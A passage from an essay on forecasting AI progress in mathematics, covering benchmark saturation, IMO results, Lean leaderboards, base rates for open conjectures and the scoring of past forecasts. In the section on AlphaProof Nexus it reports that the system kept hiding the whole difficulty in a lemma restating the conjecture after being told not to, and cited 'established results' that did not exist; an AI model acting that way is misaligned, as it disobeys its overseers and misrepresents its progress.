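k = ln(2.14) / 3 ≈ 0.25.

Suppose we call Tier 4 saturated when a system scores 95 percent, which is odds of 19. The odds must then grow from 1/15 to 19, a factor of 285. This takes ln(285) / 0.254 ≈ 22 months from launch, so the forecast is May 2027.

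But this forecast changes enormously if each of the two scores is off by a single problem:

| Problems solved in July, then October 2025 | k (per month) | Forecast date for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2, then 7 | 0.46 | August 2026 |
| 3, then 6 (the actual scores) | 0.25 | May 2027 |
| 4, then 5 | 0.08 | December 2030 |

A difference of one problem can easily happen by chance. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time but eight different problems in total.

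More data improves the forecast, but a logistic curve fitted to all six scores up to May 2026 still puts saturation in April 2027. It predicts about 75 percent for September 2026, when Astra scored 97.6 percent.

The faulty problems probably explain much of this miss. The formula assumes that scores can reach 100 percent, but on the original Tier 4 they probably could not. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with c allows for a lower ceiling, c. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A forecaster who then set c to two-thirds and fitted the same six scores would have expected a system to solve 95 percent of the sound problems by November 2026. If c is 60 percent, the forecast becomes late September.

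The close match is partly luck, since the six systems worked under different conditions and nobody knew the 60 percent figure until June. But it shows how much a forecast can depend on the quality of the answer key. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70 percent of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Some of the other problems may have seemed out of reach only because their answers in the key were wrong.

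### Competition proofs

At the IMO, contestants have to write proofs, so they cannot get full marks by guessing the answer. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, and graders can give partial credit.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the systems' solutions under the IMO's rules. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get nine hours for all six. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, the minimum for gold. The IMO's own graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, but OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own.

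Even a fair grade does not show how much computing power a system used or whether people helped it, and the IMO could not confirm either for the 2025 results. Riehl pointed out in Scientific American that AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge best, which would probably raise the students' scores too. When the website MathArena gave the same problems to five already public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, none produced a completely correct solution to any of them. Depending on which results they used, a forecaster that summer could have concluded that AI was at gold-medal level or that it could not fully solve one problem.

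The IMO is also a poor basis for a trend because it sets six new problems each year. The score needed for gold depends on how well the students do, and it rose from 29 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. After 2025, AI systems could improve their score by only one problem.

The connection to research is also weak. Buzzard has recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he could not have helped any of the research mathematicians there.

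First Proof's problems come from research, so they test something much closer to what a forecaster usually wants to know. But Abouzaid and colleagues needed 30 referees to grade four systems, and every new model would need another round of grading. That makes it hard to collect enough scores to show a trend.

### Formal-proof leaderboards

Lean can grade proofs without referees, and its developers run a public leaderboard called lean-eval. Each problem is a formal statement that needs little setup beyond Mathlib's definitions, perhaps a page. Most are theorems with a published prose proof. Anyone can submit a solution, which comparator checks automatically.

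The grading is about as reliable as grading can be, but according to Lean's description of the leaderboard, a solution only has to be correct and pass comparator. Submitters therefore do not have to disclose how many attempts failed or how much the successful one cost. The organisers also invite new problems for future releases, so forecasters have to compare scores within one release.

The organiser usually left out problems that Harmonic's system, Aristotle, could solve in a single query, because they were considered too easy. The organiser acknowledges that Aristotle's position on the leaderboard therefore understates how well it compares with its rivals.

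A Lean score also combines skill at mathematics with skill at formalization. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages of prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A system might find a brilliant argument and still score zero because it ran out of time to formalize the older theorems the argument depends on. A rising score could therefore come from better mathematics, better formalization, or just a larger Mathlib.

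### Sets of unsolved problems

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's work on benchmarks, argued in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the usual kind of test has become obsolete. Such tests use written questions that are easy to grade, take an expert a few hours, and are still answered better by experts than by AI. He thinks new benchmarks must give up at least one of these features. Sets of unsolved problems do without an expert who already knows the answer, but solutions nobody has seen before are difficult to grade.

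One way to measure progress is to choose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, for example, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. The benchmarks HorizonMath (101 problems) and Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems (50 problems) use this approach. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement.

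Easy checking can also be unreliable. HorizonMath accepts some formulas because they match a known number to many decimal places, which is good evidence that a formula is right but not a proof. In July 2026 Epoch removed two of its open problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. Epoch also estimates that 10 to 40 percent of its problems have no solution of the required kind, so a forecaster fitting a logistic curve to these scores would have to guess the curve's upper limit.

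Adamczewski, who works at Epoch, and Bloom avoided most of these difficulties by using Lean. They chose 68 conjectures from Bloom's list of Erdős problems. A system must prove or disprove each one, so a false conjecture is still a fair problem. Comparator checks every submission, and all the models get the same tools and budget.

The choice of problems was personal, as the two say, and leans towards topics that Erdős and Bloom like. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single new idea could conceivably solve all seven, raising the score by ten percentage points without a comparable improvement in mathematics generally. The benchmark also gives no credit for some results that mathematicians value, such as a proof that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous open problem.

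The problem set will also soon change. Once somebody solves a problem, the proof may enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all the models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will tend to be harder, so a falling score need not mean the models have got worse.

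### What a saturated benchmark leaves out

By September 2026, Tier 4 scores were a very poor guide to how models would do on open problems. Astra, which scored 97.6 percent, resolved two of the 68 Erdős conjectures on a budget of $300 each, while Claude Fable 5, which scored about 90 percent, resolved none.

One reason is that every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author could find in a few weeks. Somebody had already established that the question was answerable and made it precise enough for a computer to grade. In research, choosing the question can be harder than answering it. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Litt, who often finds working out what the key lemmas should say much harder than proving them. Their own benchmark doesn't test the ability to choose questions either, because Erdős and others supplied them.

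Once models can solve nearly all of Tier 4, forecasters have less reason to expect them to fail at research for lack of technical knowledge. But the benchmark can't measure how much better the next model is, because Astra has solved all but one of its 41 private problems.

Epoch tries to avoid saturation by combining many benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests can measure progress once models approach the maximum score on easier ones. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical version. The index is useful for comparing models and noticing when progress speeds up, but its points do not correspond to fixed amounts of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. We also can't tell from a score of 170 how likely a model is to prove a particular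 conjecture.

### Cost per solved problem

Cost can be a useful measure even after scores stop rising, because it can keep falling after they reach 100 percent. If two systems solve every problem but one does it for a tenth of the money, the difference matters a great deal for forecasting how many theorems AI will prove.

If each attempt costs a fixed amount and has the same chance of success, the expected cost of a solution is

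cost per attempt / chance of success.

Astra's attempts on the Erdős problems cost an average of $300 and succeeded about 3% of the time, so the cost per success was about $10,000. The two successful attempts themselves cost $218 and $247. A company that announced those two results without mentioning the 66 failures would make its system look about 40 times cheaper than it was.

The $10,000 figure is very rough because it rests on two successes in 68 attempts. A 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.4 to 10 percent, so a solution could cost anywhere from roughly $3,000 to $80,000. The problems also differ in difficulty, so the average may not apply to any of them. In further tests with larger budgets, Astra solved one of the conjectures in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, but never solved 56 others. Epoch's attempts cost more than $220,000 altogether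 and solved five conjectures, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

Cost also depends on the prices that AI companies set. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, a third solution cost $405, and Epoch had to leave it out of the official score. Forecasters who track costs over several years should therefore also record how much text a system generated and how many hours it worked, because a price cut could otherwise look like an improvement in mathematical ability.

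## Estimating a base rate from open problems

To estimate how likely anyone is to prove a particular conjecture, a forecaster can start with a base rate, provided they can find a group of similar problems and count both the solved and the unsolved ones. A score of 97.6 percent on Tier 4 does not measure this likelihood. The human record on open problems goes back centuries, but the record of AI systems on sets of open problems of a known size goes back only to 2026.

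### How long conjectures stay open

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960, with the year each one dates from. The Burnside conjecture took 60 years (1902 to 1962), the Heawood conjecture 78, the Adams conjecture eight and the Weil conjectures 24. These four average 42.5 years, which is a bad estimate of how long a conjecture stays open because the list includes only conjectures that have been proved.

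A simple correction is to divide the number of solutions by the total number of years that all the problems, solved or not, have spent open. The four conjectures give four solutions in 170 years, or one per 42.5 years. By 1973, when the last of them was solved, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 114 years. Adding just that one problem gives four solutions in 284 years, or one per 71 years.

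In December 2010 New Scientist published an estimate with this flaw. The magazine used 18 solved problems and no open ones to put the chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024 at about 50 percent. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) tried to do better by including open problems. They found dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

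Hisano and Sornette then simulated lists of conjectures, letting the number of new ones grow by 2 percent a year, roughly in line with world population. The simulated lists looked most like the real one when each open conjecture had a 1 percent chance of being solved each year. At that rate, a conjecture stays open for 100 years on average, and half of such conjectures are solved within about 69 years (the half-life). They were not very confident in this result. Other models fitted about as well, and Wikipedia probably lacks many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years, before they could become famous.

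Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a similar study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that can handle patients who are still alive when a study ends. If ten conjectures have stayed open for 50 years and somebody solves one in the next year, the estimator multiplies the fraction still open by 9/10. A conjecture that has been open for only 30 years counts in the first 30 yearly steps and then drops out. The result fits a half-life of 117 years.

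Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures better if somebody solved them, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make it look too long. Both studies relied on Wikipedia, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### From a half-life to a probability

The hazard rate is the chance per year that somebody solves a problem that is still open. If it stays constant and the half-life is h years, the chance of a solution within t years is

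1 − exp(−t ln 2 / h),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Take the Riemann hypothesis at the start of 2026, with Bergal's half-life of 117 years. The hazard rate is 0.693/117, or about 0.6 percent a year, and the chance of a solution within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.059), or about 6 percent.

If six problems are independent, the chance that all of them stay open is the product of their individual chances of staying open. So the chance that at least one is solved is 1 − exp(−6t ln 2 / h).

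| Chance of at least one solution | Half-life of 117 years | Half-life of 69 years |
|---|---|---|
| One problem, 1 year | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| One problem, 10 years | 6% | 10% |
| Six problems, 1 year | 3.5% | 6% |
| Six problems, 10 years | 30% | 45% |

The 3.5 percent is close to the estimate for 2026 based on the Millennium Prize Problems' own record. On these assumptions, the chance that exactly two of the six would be solved in one year was about 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 700 with the shorter half-life. AI systems helped to produce proofs for two in 2026, so by then the human record was no longer a good basis for forecasts.

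A constant hazard rate also means that a problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for more than 160 years, but the formula gives it the same chance of being solved in the next year as a conjecture posed yesterday. In 2012, Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41 percent chance of being settled by 2024. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41 percent is what a constant rate of 1 percent a year gives for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. Because it was still open in 2012, only the 12 years to 2024 should have counted, which gives 11 percent, or about 13 percent if the rate grows by 2 percent a year.

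### What AI systems have solved out of a known total

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that produced that month's nine Erdős proofs. The system starts from a Lean file with a conjecture's formal statement and a `sorry` where the proof should be. A language model edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The model can leave a `sorry` in a hard step and hand that step to AlphaProof. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they are, and the system builds new attempts on the best ones.

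The team ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements then in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection, with a limit of 3,000 rounds per statement. It solved nine. Lean checked the proofs, and experts on the team then confirmed that each solved statement matched the original conjecture. Each success cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures.

Many of the failed attempts would have looked like progress if written in prose. The system often put the whole difficulty into one lemma that only slightly reworded the conjecture, and kept doing so after the team told it not to. It also cited "established results" that did not exist. First Proof's referees had to find such gaps by reading, but here Lean automatically kept proofs with such gaps out of the count.

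The team also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists sequences such as the primes along with known and conjectured facts about them. Gemini had picked 500 from a pool of 2,649, looking for conjectures that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. Eight later dropped out for technical reasons. A Gemini-based agent translated the conjectures into Lean. Before trying a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. The system proved 44 conjectures, at roughly $10 each, and people reviewed the statements of all 44.

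Three months later, Epoch AI tested newer models on the same 492 conjectures (Adamczewski 2026, *OEIS Open*). Each model had a much simpler setup, with a command line, a text editor and a tool showing how much time and money remained. With up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30 percent), more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. GPT-5.5 resolved 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100 conjectures, with up to $200 for each. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate setup made a difference.

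Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost about $10 on average. If every failed attempt used its full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $18,700, or about $130 per solution.

FrontierMath Erdős is much harder. Astra resolved two of its 68 conjectures within budget and five across all its attempts. Bloom picked only those of the 652 open problems whose solutions a person could expect to publish in a high-level journal. One of the five that Astra resolved is the first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem".

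The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

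### How uncertain the rates are

The table gives each success rate with a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of underlying rates that could easily have produced the observed count.

| Problems and system | Solved | Rate | 95% interval | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements, AlphaProof Nexus | 9 | 2.5% | 1.2–4.8% | a few hundred dollars |
| 492 OEIS conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus | 44 | 8.9% | 6.6–11.8% | about $10 |
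| 492 OEIS conjectures, Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 | 30% | 26–34% | about $10 |
| 100 OEIS conjectures, Claude Fable 5 | 44 | 44% | 34–54% | up to $200 |
| 68 harder Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra within $300 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.4–10% | $218 and $247 |
| The same 68, all of Astra's attempts | 5 | 7.4% | 2.4–16% | $47 to $1,384 |

These rates are per problem tried. Converting them to a yearly hazard rate requires guessing how many systems will try the problem in a year, how much each will spend, and how much their attempts will overlap. Repeating an attempt helps less than you would expect from the averages, because Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures every time it tried them and never solved most of the others.

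The intervals account only for chance, and they treat each set of problems as a random sample of the problems one wants to forecast. For example, AlphaProof Nexus and Astra have similar rates on Erdős problems, but Bloom picked Astra's problems for their difficulty, so the similarity is not evidence that the two systems are equally good.

When a sample has few successes or none, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n attempts, it estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as

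(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule gives 3/70, or 4.3 percent, for Astra, which solved two of the 68 problems. Claude Fable 5 solved none of them, and its estimate is 1/70, or 1.4 percent, which is more sensible than zero. The estimate for AlphaProof Nexus on the 353 Erdős statements is 2.8 percent, close to the raw rate of 2.5 percent.

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before the first attempt, which is a poor assumption for famous conjectures. If a system had tried the Riemann hypothesis once and failed, the rule would give its next attempt a 33 percent chance of success. A forecaster who initially expects about one success in 100 attempts can use (s + 1) / (n + 100) instead. This gives 1 percent after a single failure, and 1.8 percent for Astra's two successes in 68. With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on what the forecaster believed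 beforehand.

### Missing failures and old solutions

Most of the famous AI results cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because the companies have not disclosed how many problems their systems tried. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI published its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI did not disclose how many. Its success rate would be 50 percent if it tried 20 problems, but 1 percent if it tried 1,000.

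Researchers can introduce a similar bias when they compare systems. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a basic version of their system, which alternates between the language model and Lean, but only on the nine Erdős statements that the full version had solved. It solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. Nobody knows how many of the 353 statements it would have solved, and it might have solved some that the full version missed.

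A problem can also be listed as "open" only because nobody has found the existing solution. In October 2025, OpenAI credited GPT-5 with solving ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A forecaster who took the claim at face value would have counted ten old solutions as new proofs. For now, FrontierMath Erdős avoids a related risk, that a model may have learned a solution during training. As of 29 October, the training data of every model tested ended by June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems.

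### Easy problems fall first

Epoch AI's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by that date. The count includes solutions by people and by systems that Epoch did not run, and many of the solutions came at once in OpenAI's October release. Solving 17 of 68 in about two months corresponds to a half-life of less than five months. If that hazard rate stayed constant, each of the remaining 51 would have an 82 percent chance of being solved within a year.

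That is probably much too high, because easier problems tend to be solved first. Suppose a list has 30 easy problems, each with a 50 percent chance of being solved in any year, and 70 hard ones, each with a 1 percent chance. We would expect about 16 of the 100 to be solved in the first year. By the fifth year, most of the easy problems would already be solved and the rate would have fallen to about 2 percent, even though the systems were just as good as before and no problem had become harder.

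Bloom's 68 conjectures had already been through such a process. People had been trying AI on his website's problems since early 2025, and the ones it solved were often obscure, and their solutions only slightly modified known methods. According to Epoch AI, Bloom guessed that AI had solved only three to five problems as important and difficult as the 68. A rate based on all the Erdős problems AI has solved would therefore be too optimistic for the 68.

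The OEIS conjectures are probably among the easier open problems. Adamczewski thinks most of them have received little attention. For 47 percent of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the conjectures. The 44 percent success rate is useful for forecasting results on other neglected conjectures about whole numbers, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the Hodge conjecture.

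### Unverified and partial solutions

Some claimed solutions never hold up, and others take months to check. *A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647* (2026) cites a paper from earlier that year that offers an AI-assisted "(possible) solution" to the problem. Bloom still considered the problem open in August, when he included it among the 68. A forecaster who counts such claims as solutions will overestimate the rate.

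The Millennium Prize Problems show how much the standard of proof can matter. By the start of 2026, one had been solved in about 160 problem-years, where a problem-year is one problem open for one year. The year 2026 adds about six more problem-years.

| What counts as a solution | Solved in 2026, out of six | Solutions since 2000 | Rate per problem per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published claim, even of a partial solution | 3 | 4 | 2.4% |
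| A formal proof of a faithful statement of the whole problem | 2 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Acceptance by the Clay Institute | 0 | 1 | 0.6% |

Dropping the Yang–Mills claim, which covers only part of that problem, lowers the rate by a quarter. Counting a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute awards its prize lowers the rate by another two-thirds, although hardly anyone doubts the other two proofs. The middle row is the best choice for forecasting what AI can prove. The bottom row is right for forecasting when the institute will next award a prize.

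Even formal proofs have to be counted carefully. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 formal statements, or 2.5 percent, but some of the nine were parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count seven problems among them, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Two of the other three are still open. The third is about the density of a set (roughly, the share of whole numbers it contains), and its answer depends on which definition of density is used. Four out of 353 would be 1.1 percent, but that is somewhat too low because the 353 also include duplicate statements of the same problem, which should be removed as well.

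The OEIS results need smaller corrections. Google DeepMind reported 44 solutions but released only 38 proofs, so the rate that outsiders can check is 7.7 percent rather than 8.9. Adamczewski first checked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with an older tool called SafeVerify. Comparator then rejected the model's solutions to five conjectures, whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, changing the total from 147 to 144.

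Faulty statements may matter more, because nobody reviewed all 147 statements, and Adamczewski expects that some are faulty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on Google DeepMind's collection, reports that contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements, even though people with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Faulty statements are often easier to settle than correct ones, so they inflate the success rate. If one in ten of Claude's 147 solutions were to a faulty statement, removing those problems from the set would lower its success rate from 30 to about 28 percent.

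### When the hazard rate keeps rising

All these calculations so far assume that the chance of solving a problem stays the same from year to year, but AI systems keep improving. Suppose the hazard rate starts at λ per year and doubles every d years. The chance of a solution within t years is then

1 − exp(−λ d (2^(t/d) − 1) / ln 2).

Here is what this gives for a problem that starts with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year:

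| How fast the hazard rate grows | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 2% | 5% |
| It doubles every 2 years | 3% | 13% |
| It doubles every year | 4% | 36% |
| It doubles every 6 months | 10% | more than 99% |

There is little evidence on how fast the hazard rate grows. A system built on a model released in February 2026 succeeded on 9 percent of 492 OEIS conjectures, and a model released in May succeeded on 30 percent of the same conjectures, at about the same cost per success. If the improvement came from the models alone, the hazard rate was doubling every few months. But the two systems also worked differently, and the newest models Adamczewski tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, beat the previous generation by only a few percentage points.

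Adamczewski found that spending ten times as much per conjecture raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. Some of the apparent year-to-year progress may therefore come from bigger budgets, which can't keep growing tenfold for long.

For forecasts of more than a year or two, the growth rate matters much more than the half-life. Switching from Bergal's half-life to Hisano and Sornette's raises the chance that a single problem is solved within five years from 3 to 5 percent. If the hazard rate also doubles every year, the chance rises to 36 percent.

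## What experts, forecasting panels and bettors predicted

Until 2026, forecasters had no data on how often AI solved open problems, so they relied on benchmark scores, expert opinion and the promises of AI companies. On the most important questions, nearly all of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They were about right on some other questions and too optimistic on a few.

### The MATH benchmark

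Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, leads the group that released MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics contests. In August 2021, the best system scored 6.9 percent. Steinhardt asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, to predict the best score as of 30 June in each of the next four years. They predicted 12.7 percent for 2022 and just over 50 percent for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high.

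Google's Minerva model reached 50.3 percent in 2022, three years earlier than forecast. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) notes that the result came out on the day the first forecast was due. The previous record was still about 7 percent, so if Google had published a day later, the same forecast would have been slightly too optimistic.

The forecasters were also far too confident. Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty they could express, but that does not fully explain their overconfidence. One of them, Eli Lifland, thought that even without the limit he would very likely have put the chance of a score as high as 50.3 percent below 5 percent. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, which faced no such limit. It gave only about a 25 percent chance that the record score would be higher than 50.3 percent by 2026.

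A year later, forecasters had adjusted. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the record in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, slightly below his own prediction. The combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was a little higher than his.

### A gold medal at the IMO

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, disagreed in late 2021 about how soon an AI system would win gold at the IMO. Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI system built before one of the 2022 to 2025 contests could win gold at that contest under its time limits, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano had started below 4 percent and raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, according to his comments on the betting market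 *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-level results in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the market should resolve to yes. Both men had been too pessimistic. Some readers of Christiano's post were closer. One estimated 30 percent, and early traders in the market pushed the price to 58 percent before another reader bet it down to 40.

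Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. He counted problem 6 as the hardest for AI unless it was of a kind that suits machines, in which case he used problem 3. In 2024, AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which his rule picked that year. In 2025, AI won gold, but neither company's system solved problem 6.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AI winning IMO gold. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts put it at 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Superforecasters gave a 9.3 percent chance to the score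 that AI systems eventually reached, and experts gave it 21.4 percent.

Metaculus had a question on when an AI would win IMO gold. A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review was surprised that the expected date had hardly moved after Minerva. But the question seems to have required the winning system to be open source, which would make the forecast partly about what companies would release. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* copied most of the question's conditions for a private bet but dropped the open-source requirement. Neither of the systems that reached gold level in July 2025 was public.

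### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Yudkowsky's 16 percent for IMO gold therefore scores (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25.

The last row of the table comes from *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question asked on Metaculus by two users, clearthis and Caracoa. In November 2024, the 73 people who had answered gave a 1 percent chance that an AI system would do so before July 2025.

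| Event | Forecaster | Year | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins IMO gold by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| The same | Christiano | 2022 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| The same | Experts in FRI's tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| The same | Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| AI solves the hardest IMO problem by 2025 | Christiano | 2022 | 4% | No | 0.002 |
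| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025 | Metaculus users | 2024 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

A forecast of 50 percent would have earned a better Brier score than all four forecasts of IMO gold. Those forecasts could still have been reasonable, because events with an 8 percent chance should happen about one time in 12. A Brier score is a much better measure of a forecaster when it is averaged over many questions.

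Christiano also compared his forecast with Yudkowsky's by taking the ratio of their probabilities. Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky earned log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 "bit" of credit when it won. If AI had failed to win gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally might now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought that would go too far, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

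### Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey 339 experts about AI every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, FRI asked 277 of the experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed.

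The forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Some of those with low forecasts pointed to how rarely such problems are solved. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on any of them.

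Hassabis was much closer. The year and a half he predicted ended in July 2026 without a solution, but OpenAI published one two months later. He had expected a different company to do it.

The LEAP forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are less informative about AI than they seem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) prints the full question, which resolves to yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution, so many panelists allowed for the institute's two-year wait. One of them, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, explained his answers to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave only 2 percent for 2027 because he thought a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to qualify in time. He gave 40 percent for 2030, about twice the panel's median, mainly because of Hassabis's statement.

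Mayland expected his 2 percent forecast to help his Brier score. If the question resolves to no, he will score 0.0004, which is almost perfect, even though AI systems helped to prove two of the six problems in 2026. If FRI decides that the institute's December statement about the Riemann proof is enough, he will score 0.96. The median expert's forecast of 60 percent by 2040 is a better guide to what the experts thought of AI, because a two-year wait matters much less over 15 years.

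Betting market prices were inconsistent. In July 2025, traders on Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, put a 31 percent chance on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* At about the same time, traders in a smaller Manifold market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put 55 percent on the years 2025 to 2029, which is practically the same event. A trader could have bought "yes" in the first market for 31 cents and bet against those years in the second for 45, paying 76 cents for a near-certain dollar. Few people bother when the money may be tied up for four years, a problem that traders also raised in the discussion of Christiano's bet. Prices in small, long-running markets therefore deserve little weight.

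Both markets covered all six open problems together, so the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in particular had to be lower. If the six were independent and equally likely to fall, a 31 percent chance for at least one would mean

1 − 0.69^(1/6) ≈ 6 percent

for each. The LEAP experts' 10 percent by 2027 would mean less than 2 percent each. The Riemann hypothesis probably deserved less than an equal share, since the optimists on the panel thought Navier–Stokes and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture suited AI better.

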